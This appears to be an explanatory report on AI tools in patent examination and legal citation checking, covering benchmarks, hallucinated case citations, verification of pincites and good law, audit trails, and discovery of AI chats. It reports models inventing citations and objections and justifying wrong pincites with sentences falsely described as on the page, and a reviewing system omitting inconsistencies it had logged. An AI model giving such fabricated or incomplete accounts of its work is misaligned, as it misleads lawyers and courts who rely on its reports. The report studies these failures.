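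The larger model made the opposite error. Its scores imply that it classified only about 43% of the granted claims as new, although it marked 82% of the text that applicants had added during examination as new. The final step, another call to the model, apparently often contradicted the findings on the features, and nothing required its verdict to follow from them. A simple program that applied the anticipation rule to the chart, like the formula for clause 12, would at least keep the conclusion consistent with the findings.

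The passage scores are low partly because the answer key lists only the passages the examiner cited. An examiner who has found the lid sensor in paragraph 12 doesn't need to cite paragraph 30 as well, so a model that cites paragraph 30 loses points even though its answer is good. When Knappich and colleagues gave partial credit for similar wording, the best score rose from 20.9 to 44.1. But finding passages may not be the main obstacle to a correct verdict, because the smaller model's verdicts hardly improved when they gave it the examiners' own passages.

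Verdict accuracy can also mislead a buyer of such a system. A small classifier that was given only the claim, and no earlier document, got 75% of the verdicts right and beat every language model. It had learned that granted claims tend to contain words such as "wherein" and "characterized", which applicants add when they narrow a claim. The language models did not appear to use this shortcut. A vendor who reports 75% accuracy on novelty may therefore have a product that does not compare claims with the prior art.

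*PatentAgentBench* points to the same weak step in newer models, using 30 claim charts annotated by patent experts. Its best performer, Claude Opus 5 in Hermes, scored 74 for identifying the features of the claim but 55 for matching them to the evidence. Roughly three-quarters of its judgments about whether a feature was disclosed were correct. Other combinations of model and agent scored close to zero because they rarely produced a chart. DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenClaw used its whole output allowance on reasoning in all 30 cases.

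### Office actions and the replies to them

An examiner reports the result of these comparisons in an office action, which allows the application or explains the objections to it. *PatRe* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected the complete records of 480 recent US patents, including 1,075 office actions, and asked ten models to write both the office actions and the applicants' replies. The models, which included GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were fairly small or from 2025.

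The best models matched the examiner's decision about 53% of the time. Since 479 of the actions were allowances, answering "allowance" every time would have scored about 45%. When given the documents the examiner and applicant had cited, the models chose legal grounds more accurately but did not reliably make better decisions. They also tended to object too much, and invented conflicts with the prior art in applications the office had allowed. Wang and colleagues report these error rates by legal ground.

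| Ground | Invented objections | Missed objections |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 47.5% | 40.3% |
| Obviousness | 47.6% | 7.6% |
| Clarity and adequate description | 60.0% | 19.9% |
| Eligible subject matter | 72.8% | 48.8% |

A model's obviousness objection is weak evidence of a real problem, and its failure to raise a novelty objection is weak evidence that the claim is novel. Some errors can be spotted without any patent knowledge. For example, one sample office action rejects all 30 claims and then declares claims 1 and 26 allowable.

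The models did much better at replying to an examiner than at writing office actions. A second model graded the texts for soundness and gave GPT-5-mini's replies 8.7 out of 10, against 3.1 for its office actions written with the cited documents. Three doctoral students in intellectual property, who rated a sample without knowing which model wrote each text, gave the replies 5.9 and the office actions 2.4. Their ratings confirmed that replying is easier for the models, but showed that the grading model had scored the replies far too high.

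Hu and colleagues found much worse results on replies, even with newer models. Patent experts had set 80 out of 100 as the threshold for a usable reply, and most combinations never reached it. The best, GPT-5.6-Sol in Hermes, reached it in 9 of 40 cases. *PatRe* grades only the argument, while their benchmark, *PatentAgentBench*, also requires suitable amendments to the claims and accurate facts and citations. In Claude Code, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 94 for responding to every objection but 29 for understanding the case and 9 for factual and citation accuracy. *PatentAgentBench* is more relevant to a signatory, who answers for the facts as well as the argument.

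Patent professionals played a larger part in *PatentAgentBench* than in *PatRe*. Its 31 experts included examiners, patent agents and lawyers, who reviewed the cases and scoring criteria, although a model graded the drafts and replies. Both benchmarks score the systems' output, but neither measures whether an attorney working from a model's chart finds more errors or finishes sooner.

The models' relative strength in replying suggests an easy way to test a chart. A reviewer can give the model the chart on Berg and Berg's full text, and ask for the applicant's best reply. A good reply would be that the phone in paragraph 14 is not on the lid. Models often get the facts of a case wrong, so the reviewer would still have to check the reply against paragraph 14.

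## How are citations verified, and what do automatic checkers miss?

A citation to a US case contains several details that can each be wrong. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) breaks down the example *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993). The decision starts on page 762 of volume 997 of F.2d, a reporter (a series of published decisions), and the cited passage is on page 767. The Tenth Circuit decided the case in 1993. Even if these details are correct, the decision may not support the sentence that cites it, or a later court may have overruled it. A full check therefore has six steps.

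| Check | Example of a failure | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183", from a reporter that does not exist | Database lookup |
| Name and reference match | *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, 995 F.2d 348, where that page belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum* | Database lookup |
| The pincite is right | Page 511 instead of 514 | A copy with page numbers, and a reading of the page |
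| The quotation is exact | "resides within" where the court wrote "falls within" | Text match |
| The source supports the proposition | *Blackwell v. Eskin*, cited for a point about defamation that it does not discuss | A lawyer's reading |
| The source is still good law | A higher court has overruled the decision | A citator, then a lawyer's reading |

A citator is a service that shows how later decisions have treated a case. The verification steps run roughly from clerical work to legal judgment, and a citation can pass several steps and fail the next. The quotation from Berg's paragraph 14 in the vacuum cup chart was real, exact and correctly located, but it did not disclose a display on the lid. The order of difficulty is different for software, which does worst on page numbers.

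### How often general models invent citations

*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which Dahl and colleagues asked early general-purpose models about federal court cases and measured hallucination rates from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. These rates measure wrong answers to questions, not the share of false citations in a draft.

Liu and colleagues measured that share. They collected court filings in which AI had invented citations and wrote prompts to produce similar documents. One prompt asks for an objection to a judge's recommendation that a plaintiff pay the court fees, with relevant cases. They gave 92 such prompts to eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. They looked up more than 8,000 citations in Westlaw and CourtListener, a free database run by a nonprofit. They counted a citation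 as false if the case did not exist or the name and reference belonged to different cases.

About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% with the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001 against the August 2024 version of GPT-4o). If errors are independent, a document with ten citations has about a 12% chance of containing at least one false citation at GPT-4o's best rate and a 49% chance at GPT-5.1's.

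The later models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones. Other courts had cited the typical case from GPT-3.5 more than 500 times, but that figure was as low as 105 for one GPT-4o model. The GPT-4o models cited the most obscure cases and made the fewest errors, so obscurity alone does not explain GPT-5.1's errors. Little-known cases do take reviewers longer to check.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the problem will not correct itself as models improve. Testing eight models from one company isn't enough to establish that, especially since the series ends in late 2025 and current models may do better. The results do show that a new release isn't always safer than the one before. The reported errors are a lower bound, because the study counted a citation to a real case as correct even when the case didn't support the point it was cited for.

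Language models seem to cite statutes more reliably than cases. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), 66.9% of the models' references to precedents were false, compared with 14.8% of their references to laws. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, which are now old. One likely reason for the gap is that a legal code numbers its articles consecutively, so even a guessed number will usually match an existing article. Checking that a cited article exists is therefore much less informative than checking that a cited case exists.

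### A benchmark with seeded errors

To test whether AI can check citations, Liu and colleagues took 1,000 excerpts from 245 federal appeal briefs and seeded errors in half of the excerpts. The briefs were filed before 2022, when few lawyers could have used AI to write them. The researchers invented cases by combining a made-up reporter with random numbers, and created mismatches by swapping in the name or reference of another real case. They also moved pincites to an earlier page of the same decision, replaced a word or two of a quotation with synonyms, and had a model rewrite statements so that the cited case no longer supported them. They added 300 summaries of decisions, written by models for the 2024 study, of which only 42 were correct.

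Most systems in the test worked as agents that could search CourtListener and the web, open a decision, search its text and choose what to do next. The agent recorded every citation, quotation and statement in the excerpt as correct, false or pending, and had 30 steps to finish. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 used its own software with similar tools. The table gives recall (the share of errors found) by error type and overall precision (the share of flags that were right).

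| | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3.6-27B | Claude Code, Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93.5% |
| Name and reference mismatch | 100% | 100% | 96.5% | 83.8% |
| Wrong pincite | 52.8% | 18.9% | 50.9% | 3.6% |
| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 78.6% | 64.3% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented content | 83.2% | 60.3% | 48.9% | 66.4% |
| Recall, all errors | 84.4% | 66.9% | 65.0% | 62.8% |
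| Precision, all flags | 40.8% | 16.9% | 28.9% | 76.1% |

Tools helped GPT-5 considerably. Without them, it found only 58.2% of the errors. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 314 errors, of which the GPT-5 agent found 265. Its precision implies about 385 false alarms across 390 excerpts, or roughly one per excerpt. Claude Code raised only about 60 false alarms but missed about 117 errors. Because the two agents used different software, the comparison doesn't show which model checks citations better.

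The perfect scores on nonexistent cases overstate how well the systems detect fabricated citations. A fabricated citation in a real filing usually names a real reporter, but the test included "Cal. Rptr. 4th," which many lawyers would recognize as wrong without looking anything up. The researchers also left alone every citation that CourtListener could not find, so the test hardly covers invented Westlaw numbers, which do occur in filings. One filing they describe gave *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* a Westlaw number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*.

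The GPT-5 agent also found more than ten mistakes that the lawyers themselves had made years earlier, such as citing volume 587 of the Supreme Court's reports instead of 567. A checker like this is therefore worth running even on briefs written without AI.

### What the database contains

An existence check can only find citations that are in its database. In a Ukrainian study, *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, Ovcharov (2026) asked four models 100 legal questions and looked up every statute article they cited in a database of citations taken from court decisions. In May 2026, the database held about 467,000 citation records, and between 15% and 21% of the models' citations were missing from it. Ten weeks later, after an update had expanded the database to 331 million records, the same program checked the same answers and found 0.1% to 1.1% of the citations missing.

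The ranking of the four models also changed. No difference between any two of them was statistically reliable at either size, so a buyer who had chosen a model from the first ranking would have been relying on noise.

The smaller database had gaps in whole areas of law. One answer about customs violations cited articles 461 to 466 of the Customs Code, the chapter on that subject, and the check rejected all six. Ovcharov checked 54 rejected citations from a fifth system against a separate register of legislation, and all 54 were real articles.

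Only four of 1,108 different citations were missing from the larger database. Two were plainly invented, including article 1522 of a Civil Code that ends at article 1308. A third was a real article that no court in the database had cited. The fourth, article 261 of the Labor Code, falls within the code's range but appears in no edition in the register. Parliament may have repealed it, the register may be incomplete, or the model may have made it up. A failed lookup can't distinguish between these cases, so a reviewer should check another source before concluding that a citation is fabricated.

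Checkers can also flag genuine American case citations as false when a database search fails to find them. CourtListener could not find about 10% of the citations in the briefs that Liu and colleagues collected, mostly because the citations used Westlaw or Lexis numbers. Of the 132 such citations in the test set, all genuine, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 87 as false, GPT-5 flagged 33 and Claude Code flagged 14. The better systems looked elsewhere before deciding. When CourtListener had no record of *Walters v. Benedict College*, for example, GPT-5 searched the web and found a federal court document that cited it.

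That result was right, but the method is risky because the same search would probably also confirm *Hockett v. City of Topeka*, the invented case whose citation appears in the *Lexos* opinion. Finding a document that cites a case is weaker evidence that the case exists than finding the case itself, so a checker should record which it found.

Nobody owns the text of American judicial decisions, but reading them can be expensive. The federal courts' system, PACER, charges by the page, and commercial providers may bill up to $100 for a search. In Canada, a nonprofit run by the law societies publishes judgments from all the country's courts for free on CanLII, with nearly complete coverage since 2001. This is why an Ontario tribunal could say that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". Liu and colleagues want similar public access in the United States, which would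 most help people without a lawyer. Free access would make checking cheaper, but the Canadian entries in Charlotin's database suggest that it wouldn't ensure people check.

### Why page numbers are so hard

The page numbers that American lawyers cite often come from commercial publishers' editions, and free copies of the same decisions may not include them. About a fifth of the decisions that the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. For example, GPT-5 had to check two short quotations from *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter* cited to pages 608–09 of the Supreme Court Reporter. It found both quotations in CourtListener's copy, but that copy had no page markers, and a web search did not settle which pages they were on. GPT-5 left the pincite as pending and raised no flag. The pincite was correct, but an incorrect one would also have gone unflagged.

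The figures imply 53 wrong pincites. GPT-5 missed about 25 of them, which is half of everything it missed. Claude Code evidently found almost none, although its 3.6% has a published margin of error of 14 points, so the exact value means little. When a lookup failed, Claude Code tended to search for the text of the case instead, which confirms the content but not the reference. This may also explain some of the mismatches it overlooked.

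A copy with page numbers would not solve the problem on its own. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested whether models could tell if a cited page supported a statement when given the page's text. The test used about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from briefs, some of them altered to point to a different case or to a different page of the same case. All fourteen model configurations caught at least 93% of the citations swapped for one from an unrelated document. When the replacement was another case cited in the same opinion, recall fell to between 74% and 93%. The models did much worse when only the page was wrong.

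| Model | Opinions: wrong page caught | Opinions: sound citations flagged | Briefs: wrong page caught | Briefs: sound citations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 34.9% | 79.6% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 82.0% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 82.7% | 11.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 54.0% | 5.4% |

GPT-4o's recall on opinions was the highest of all, but it also flagged a third of the sound citations in opinions and half of those in briefs. Some of the errors in the table may be mistakes in the answer key. Three legal analysts who labeled a sample agreed with the key on 88% of the citations from opinions and 84% of those from briefs.

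The models' reasons for accepting a wrong page are more worrying than the misses. In one example, a court had written that statements "must be analyzed in context", and Verma changed the pincite to a page about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and justified its answer with a sentence that was not on the page, though it described the sentence as explicitly there. About two-thirds of GPT-5's missed errors came with a reason of this kind, so a reviewer who reads only the reason would be falsely reassured.

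In 92% of the missed examples that contained a quotation, the quoted words did not appear on the cited page. An ordinary text search would have caught those errors with almost no effort, so a checking system should run that search first and use the model only for questions the search can't answer. It should also search for any passage the model quotes in support, as the Los Angeles court assistant does.

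Verma tried a stricter prompt that told models to look for the quoted words and to reject pages that were merely on the same topic. On opinions, GPT-5's recall for wrong pages rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, while its false-alarm rate, the share of sound citations it flagged, rose from 11.6% to 16.9%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a larger increase in false alarms on briefs, from 12.0% to 36.7%, as its recall rose from 74.8% to 91.0%. Verma concludes that the prompt makes models flag more citations of every kind rather than better separate wrong pages from right ones. Claude Opus 4.6 looks like an exception, since its recall on opinions rose 15 points and its false-alarm rate only one, although it still missed almost half of the wrong pages.

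### Does the source support the statement?

Results look much better when a model has the whole decision and the error is in the substance. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested seven models on explanatory parentheticals, the short notes American lawyers put after a citation, such as "(holding that the notice was invalid)". Their benchmark has 3,396 notes on 85 decisions of New York's highest court. About a quarter are accurate, half contradict the decision, and a quarter add something the decision doesn't contain. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, classified 97% of the notes correctly.

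This figure differs from Verma's largely because the tasks differ. A statement that contradicts the decision is false whichever part of the decision is checked, whereas in Verma's hardest test the statement may be true of the case but attributed to the wrong place in it. The 97% may also be slightly too high, because Gemini 3 Flash extracted the model examples from real briefs and apparently also wrote the test statements.

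Missing support was harder to detect than contradiction. On average, the models accepted 4.3% of the statements that the decision contradicted but 15.4% of those it did not address. Llama 3.3 accepted almost half of the unaddressed statements. This matters in practice because a drafting model is more likely to add a plausible detail, or a precedent that the court never mentioned, than to reverse a famous holding.

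The models also had trouble identifying whose view a decision was stating. When a statement attributed a dissenting judge's view to the majority, or the other way round, average accuracy was 86%, and two models scored 77%.

Some of the errors are debatable. One decision cited only a section number of New York's traffic law, and the test statement described the offense as leaving the scene of an accident with personal injury. The description is accurate, but those words do not appear in the decision, so the benchmark counts an answer of "supported" as wrong. Most lawyers would probably accept the statement. A checker can use either the strict standard or the practical one, but the reviewer has to know which one it uses, or the flags will be confusing.

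A second checker can catch some of what the first one misses. At least three of the seven models were wrong on each of 290 statements, but all seven were wrong together on only eight. Demir and Canbaz therefore suggest combining models, but their models all had the full text. Checkers that search the same incomplete database, or the same copy without page numbers, are likely to fail together. If any one of them can raise a flag, their false alarms also add up.

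Rules on what signers certify are beginning to cover the content of cited authorities. Under Florida's new rule, a signer may be vouching only that each authority exists and is correctly referenced. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that Texas has proposed a rule that would also cover quotations and holdings. A signer there could not rely only on looking up the citation.

### Is it still good law?

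A real decision, accurately quoted, can still mislead if a later court has rejected it. Higher courts reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions, according to earlier research cited in *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026). That paper describes a tool that searches a public defender office's own briefs and guidance, which include warnings about overturned cases. The researchers decided against searching raw case law, partly because they had no dependable way to filter out overturned decisions. CourtListener also doesn't show whether a decision is still good law.

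American lawyers normally use a commercial citator for this check, the main ones being Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite. Their editors read later decisions, record how each one treats the earlier case, and display a colored warning if the treatment is negative. Two published comparisons of the services have shown that they make mistakes too.

Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *Validate Your Authority*, tested whether models could do the editors' job of labeling how a later decision treats an earlier one. They used 239 pairs of decisions that a law librarian's study had already checked, and gave each model the paragraphs of the later decision that discuss the earlier one. The labels showed, for example, whether the later court had invalidated the earlier decision, criticized it, or only distinguished it, which means finding that it does not apply because the facts differ. Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled 79.1%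 of the pairs correctly using five broad labels, and GPT-5-mini labeled 67.7% correctly using sixteen narrow ones.

These scores are less impressive than they look. "Limited or distinguished" was an acceptable answer for 156 of the 239 pairs, so a program that always gave it would have scored 65% on the broad labels. Gemini missed 9 of the 30 "invalidated" pairs, and that label matters most. The models also did not have to find the later decision or the relevant paragraphs, which is much of a citator's work. A lawyer still has to read the decisions a citator finds, because a court can overrule a case on one point and leave the cited point intact.

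Checkers can also make mistakes when a statute has changed since the decision that cites it. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) compared 156,650 Thai court decisions with current legislation and found that just over half cite at least one provision that parliament has since amended or repealed. In one 2014 case, a woman claimed a social security payment after her sister died, and the Supreme Court refused because the Act did not list siblings as heirs. A 2015 amendment added them, so a checker that uses the current text would mark a correct account of the case as wrong.

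Giving 13 models the current text of amended sections lowered their scores by an average of 0.25 points out of 10. The loss was 0.45 points where the rule itself had changed, and there was no loss where only the wording had changed. Where the section had been repealed, leaving no current text to cite, the loss was 0.79. Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 53 legal benchmarks and found that none tests whether a model used the right version of the law. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a model with a high score for legal accuracy cites the right version, and should look for the date of the text beside every cited provision. The right version is usually the one in force at the time of the events in dispute, which may not be the newest.

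### A hundred citations, five of them bad

Suppose a brief contains 100 citations, of which 5 are bad, and a checker finds 80% of the bad citations and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones. The checker catches 5 × 0.8 = 4 bad citations, misses 1 and raises 95 × 0.1 = 9.5 false alarms. The lawyer has to investigate 13 or 14 flags to find 4 errors, so the checker's precision is about 30%.

In general, if p is the share of citations that are bad, r the recall and f the share of good citations that the checker flags,

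precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

The same checker gives very different results on different documents.

| Bad citations in 100 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | 5 | 7.5 | 73% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 9.5 | 30% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 9.9 | 7% |

The first row resembles a benchmark with seeded errors. In the dataset of Liu and colleagues, about 25% of citations are bad (1,107 of 4,499). A careful lawyer's brief should contain a much smaller share, so a checker's precision will be lower there even if it works equally well. If the test excerpts had a proportional share of the good citations and each false alarm concerned a different one, Claude Code flagged roughly 6% of good citations and GPT-5 roughly 37%. At those rates, on a brief with 5 bad citations in 100, Claude Code's precision would fall from 76% to about 36%, and GPT-5's from 41% to about 11%.

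Recall may not carry over to real filings either, because it depends on the mix of errors, and real filings have their own mix. It probably also depends on length. Half of the test excerpts had two citations or fewer, and GPT-5 still ran out of steps on 29.5% of them, which accounts for over a third of the errors it missed. The longest brief the researchers collected has more than 1,000 citations.

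The arithmetic also shows that a clean result proves little. With 80% recall and independent errors, the chance of catching all five bad citations is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so a lawyer who resolves every flag correctly would still file at least one bad citation two times out of three. Errors in a real draft are often not independent, since one faulty search or one recurring flaw in the model can produce several of the same kind. If all five were wrong pincites, a checker with Claude Code's measured recall would find none of them about 83% of the time. It would also never flag an omission, such as the missing section 21 in the Arden memo.

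A citation without a flag may not have been checked. Among the genuine citations that CourtListener lacked, GPT-5 confirmed 40 from other sources, left 33 undecided and did not check some of the rest. A report that lists only flags doesn't show these differences. For each citation, the reviewer needs to see which of the six checks the system ran, which source it opened, and whether the result was confirmed, contradicted, not found or not checked.

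## What should an audit trail record, and what can it prove?

An audit trail is the stored record of how an analysis came about, and a list of citation checks is only one part of it. Judges have started asking for the other parts. *Whiting v. City of Athens* (Bush, 2026) describes an order that the Sixth Circuit sent to two lawyers after finding over two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact in their briefs. The order required them to supply a copy of every authority with the quoted text highlighted, name who wrote the briefs, disclose any ghostwriting or use of generative AI, and explain how they had checked the citations.

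The lawyers answered none of this and argued, among other things, that privilege excused them from answering. In its response, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the court accepted that it may not force lawyers to hand over their notes, earlier drafts or legal advice, but held that "whether and how the briefs were cite-checked" is none of these.

In another case, a magistrate judge told Tricia Lindsay, a New York lawyer, to give a "complete and detailed description" of how she drafted two briefs that cited invented cases. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate*, she described her "typical" process, which includes checking every case name and reference by hand against a legal database. The judge found that she could not have done this check for these briefs, because it would have exposed the invented citations at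 once. She later suggested that AI features in Lexis might have produced them, but gave no specifics. The judge fined her $2,500 and counted her failure to give the full description as evidence of bad faith. A stored record might not have helped her, but it would have shown where each citation came from.

Some judges ask for less. In *Lexos*, the judge asked in the first order which AI platform the lawyers had used and whether their client knew, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Slams Patent Lawyers for AI-Hallucinated Cites in Brief* (2025).

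### One proposition and its record

The log entry below is invented, but it cites a real decision. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) let prosecutors read a defendant's exchanges with the AI model Claude. One question was whether the exchanges were work product, meaning material that is prepared for a lawsuit and that the other side normally can't obtain.

Suppose a lawyer is advising a company whose finance director has asked a public chatbot about a threatened lawsuit. The final memo contains this sentence: "In federal court in Manhattan, chats that a client started without a lawyer's direction are probably not work product (*Heppner*, pp 9–10)."

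| Field | Question it answers | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What did the lawyer ask for? | "Are a client's own chats with a public AI tool work product? Federal court, Manhattan. Give pages." |
| Documents supplied | What did the model have to work from? | Chronology of the dispute (doc 3); not the chats |
| Model and version | Which system wrote the draft, and on what terms? | Firm's closed research tool, release 4.2, terms of 1 May 2026 |
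| Date | How current is the answer? | 8 June 2026, 10.14 |
| Searches | Where did the system look? | "AI" AND "work product"; federal decisions only; 14 results |
| Passages retrieved | Which text did the model receive? | *Heppner*, pp 9–10, stored in full |
| Draft | What did the model write? | "Chats with an AI tool are not work product (*Heppner*, p 9)." |
| Automatic checks | What did software test? | Case exists: confirmed. Page: confirmed. Support: not checked |
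| Sources opened | Who read what? | Amara Cole, *Heppner*, pp 1–12 |
| Human edits | What changed, and why? | Limited to chats "started without a lawyer's direction", because the ruling depends on that (pp 9–10, 12); added the court and "probably" |
| Approval | Who accepted which version? | Jonas Reed, version 3, 9 June 2026 |

The model's draft passed both automatic checks, but it was too broad. Rakoff stressed that the defendant had acted on his own, and on page 7 he left open whether privilege might have applied if a lawyer had told the defendant to use Claude. Someone who reads only the final memo can't tell why it matters that the claim is limited to chats no lawyer directed, and might delete that limit to save space. The reason recorded beside the edit should prevent that.

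The entry also shows that the system searched only federal decisions. Four days earlier, in *Assini v. Hayward*, a New York state judge had quashed a subpoena for a litigant's entire ChatGPT account. According to the law firm Jones Walker, she held that using an AI tool does not waive work-product protection. If the opponent sues in state court, the memo will also need a search of state decisions.

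Thomson Reuters' *Generative AI Balancing Innovation with Human Oversight* describes the source-linked footnotes in its CoCounsel tool as an audit trail. These footnotes help a reviewer open the source, but they leave most of the fields in this table empty.

### Running the prompt again

A reviewer can't count on recreating a draft by rerunning its prompt, because the software usually picks each token partly at random. If a model answers "protected" in 70% of runs and "not protected" in 30%, the chance that a second run agrees with the first is 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. Rerunning the prompt therefore can't show that somebody altered the log or that the original answer is right.

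The quality of the work can also vary between runs. In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) had an AI system write four separate reviews of each of 1,000 scientific papers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reviews scored 0.57 on average, while the best of the four for each paper averaged 0.65. Other models scored the reviews, so part of the gap may be noise in the scores.

Most lawyers use models that run on a provider's computers, and the provider can change or withdraw them. The eight models that Liu and colleagues tested for false citations had each been the default in free ChatGPT at some point over about two years, so an audit trail that records only "ChatGPT" doesn't identify the model. Databases also change. In Ovcharov's Ukrainian study, most of the citations that a program had rejected passed the same check ten weeks later because the database had grown.

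The record has to contain the output and the retrieved passages themselves, with the dates of the searches. It is also better evidence if the people whose work it documents can't change it unnoticed. One common safeguard is to store a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, somewhere outside their control. If anyone later edits the file, its hash will no longer match the stored one. But a match proves only that the file hasn't changed since the hash was stored, so its entries could have been false from the start.

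### When the conclusion matches the log and the log is wrong

Fang and colleagues also measured how far a detailed log can be trusted, though they tested this in peer review of machine-learning papers, not legal or patent analysis. The system they tested, ProReviewer, reads a paper section by section and logs claims, open questions and notes. Each entry has a number, the section it came from and a history of changes. The software rejects any strength or weakness in the review that doesn't cite an existing entry.

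Two expert reviewers audited 120 of these strengths and weaknesses from 30 papers, and the 172 log entries behind them. They found that the log supported 98.3% of the points, but only 87.2% of the entries were faithful to the paper. For 84.2% of the points, the log supported the point and the entries behind it were faithful to the paper.

Of the 120 points, 19 failed, and 17 of those 19 had full support in the log. A reader who compared the review only with its log would have accepted all 17, because the mismatch was between the log and the source.

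Some of the bad entries contained a number from the wrong row or column of a table. One listed an error of 0.5251 for a setting where the actual error was 0.5336. Others included an explanation that wasn't in the paper. The claim chart for the vacuum cup had the same kind of flaw, since its conclusion followed correctly from a wrong entry for Berg's paragraph 14.

These rates can't be carried over to legal work, because the system used a small model, the papers were all about machine learning, and only one person judged most of them. The audit also didn't look for omissions. In a separate test, Fang and colleagues ran ProReviewer on 115 papers from an earlier dataset. Other researchers had planted one logical error in each paper, and ProReviewer's reviews mentioned 27% of the errors. A full log of the reviews that missed the error would mostly document how the system missed it.

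Fang and colleagues examined 50 cases in which the system's review missed an altered conclusion in a paper. In 44% of them, the system had noted the inconsistency in its log but left it out of the review. A lawyer with a similar log should therefore check it for doubts and contrary findings that the draft omits.

A record of how findings changed is also useful. In a sample of 30 revised entries weighted toward difficult cases, 26 were faithful to the paper. The other four had all been revised several times or had their original verdict reversed. If a system overwrites earlier findings, the reviewer can't see which assessments changed, and these seem worth checking first.

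### Evidence that somebody checked, and checked well

In a lawsuit over layoffs at the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, a lawyer named Greaves filed an AI-drafted motion that contained several fake quotations. According to Bloomberg Government's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case*, he said he had sent the draft to an associate for fact-checking and had looked at the cited cases to confirm that they applied, but hadn't compared the quotations with the decisions.

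An audit trail could truthfully have recorded that an associate received the draft and that Greaves opened the cases, but neither entry would show that the quotations were right. To show that, the record has to state what the checker compared and the result, for example "quotation compared with p 9, exact". A reviewer can also note briefly why the passage supports the statement. Someone who hasn't read the passage could still write that note, but less easily than they could tick a checkbox.

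A good check can also go out of date before filing. In *Green Building Initiative v. Green Globe*, a lawyer found authorities on Westlaw, then used Microsoft's Copilot to improve the brief's grammar and wording. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hallucinated Citations Created When Using Generative AI* (2025) quotes the lawyer's account of how editing led to invented citations. A log of the Westlaw research would have been accurate, but it would not have described the brief the court received. The audit trail should therefore record which version each check covered, and software should list every citation and quotation that changed afterwards so that someone can recheck it.

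National Law Review's *Attorney Accountability Is the Missing Layer in Legal AI* (2026) proposes that firms store who approved each AI output and when, so that colleagues can rely on approved work. The approver's name and the date belong in the record. But the motion in the Chicago lead-paint case had approval; several partners had worked on it, and each trusted another to check the law. A colleague who reuses an approved memo also needs to see what the approver opened and whether the law has changed since the approval.

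Direct evidence of competence has to come from outside the log. A firm could have a second person compare a random sample of entries with the sources, as Fang and colleagues did. The sample has to be fairly large to prove much. Even if the second reader finds no errors in 30 entries, the true error rate could be nearly 10%, because a rate of 9.5% would produce no errors in a sample of 30 about one time in twenty.

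### Can the other side obtain the record?

A detailed audit trail contains client secrets and the lawyer's doubts about the case. In US litigation, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. Katten's *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026) explains that courts generally treat prompts, outputs and chat histories like other electronic records. An opponent may therefore obtain them unless a legal protection applies.

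Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between lawyer and client for the purpose of legal advice. The work-product doctrine covers material prepared for litigation and protects a lawyer's opinions and strategy most strongly. Arnold & Porter's *Emerging Framework on AI Prompts Privilege and Discovery* (2026) concludes that prompts a lawyer writes as part of litigation strategy probably get this stronger protection. The leading decision is *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (August 2024). According to Inside Class Actions' *A Closer Look The Discoverability of Artificial Intelligence Prompts* (2026), a second California federal court agreed in *Concord v. Anthropic* (May 2025) that lawyers' prompts and the resulting outputs are work product.

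The cases on clients and witnesses are less consistent.

| Ruling | Who used the tool | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Warner v. Gilbarco*, February 2026 | Party without a lawyer | Protected |
| *Heppner*, February 2026 | Defendant with a lawyer, on his own initiative | Not protected |
| *Morgan v. V2X*, March 2026 | Party without a lawyer | Protected in principle, but he had to name the tool |
| *Conservation Law Foundation*, May 2026 | Expert witness | Prompts open to discovery |
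| *Tate Group*, June 2026 | Party to a business dispute | Chats protected, but not the list of material shared with ChatGPT |
| *Shealy v. Seaside*, 2026 | Partner of a party who had a lawyer | Not protected |
| *Villanueva*, September 2026 | Expert witness | Prompts and drafts protected, case summaries not |

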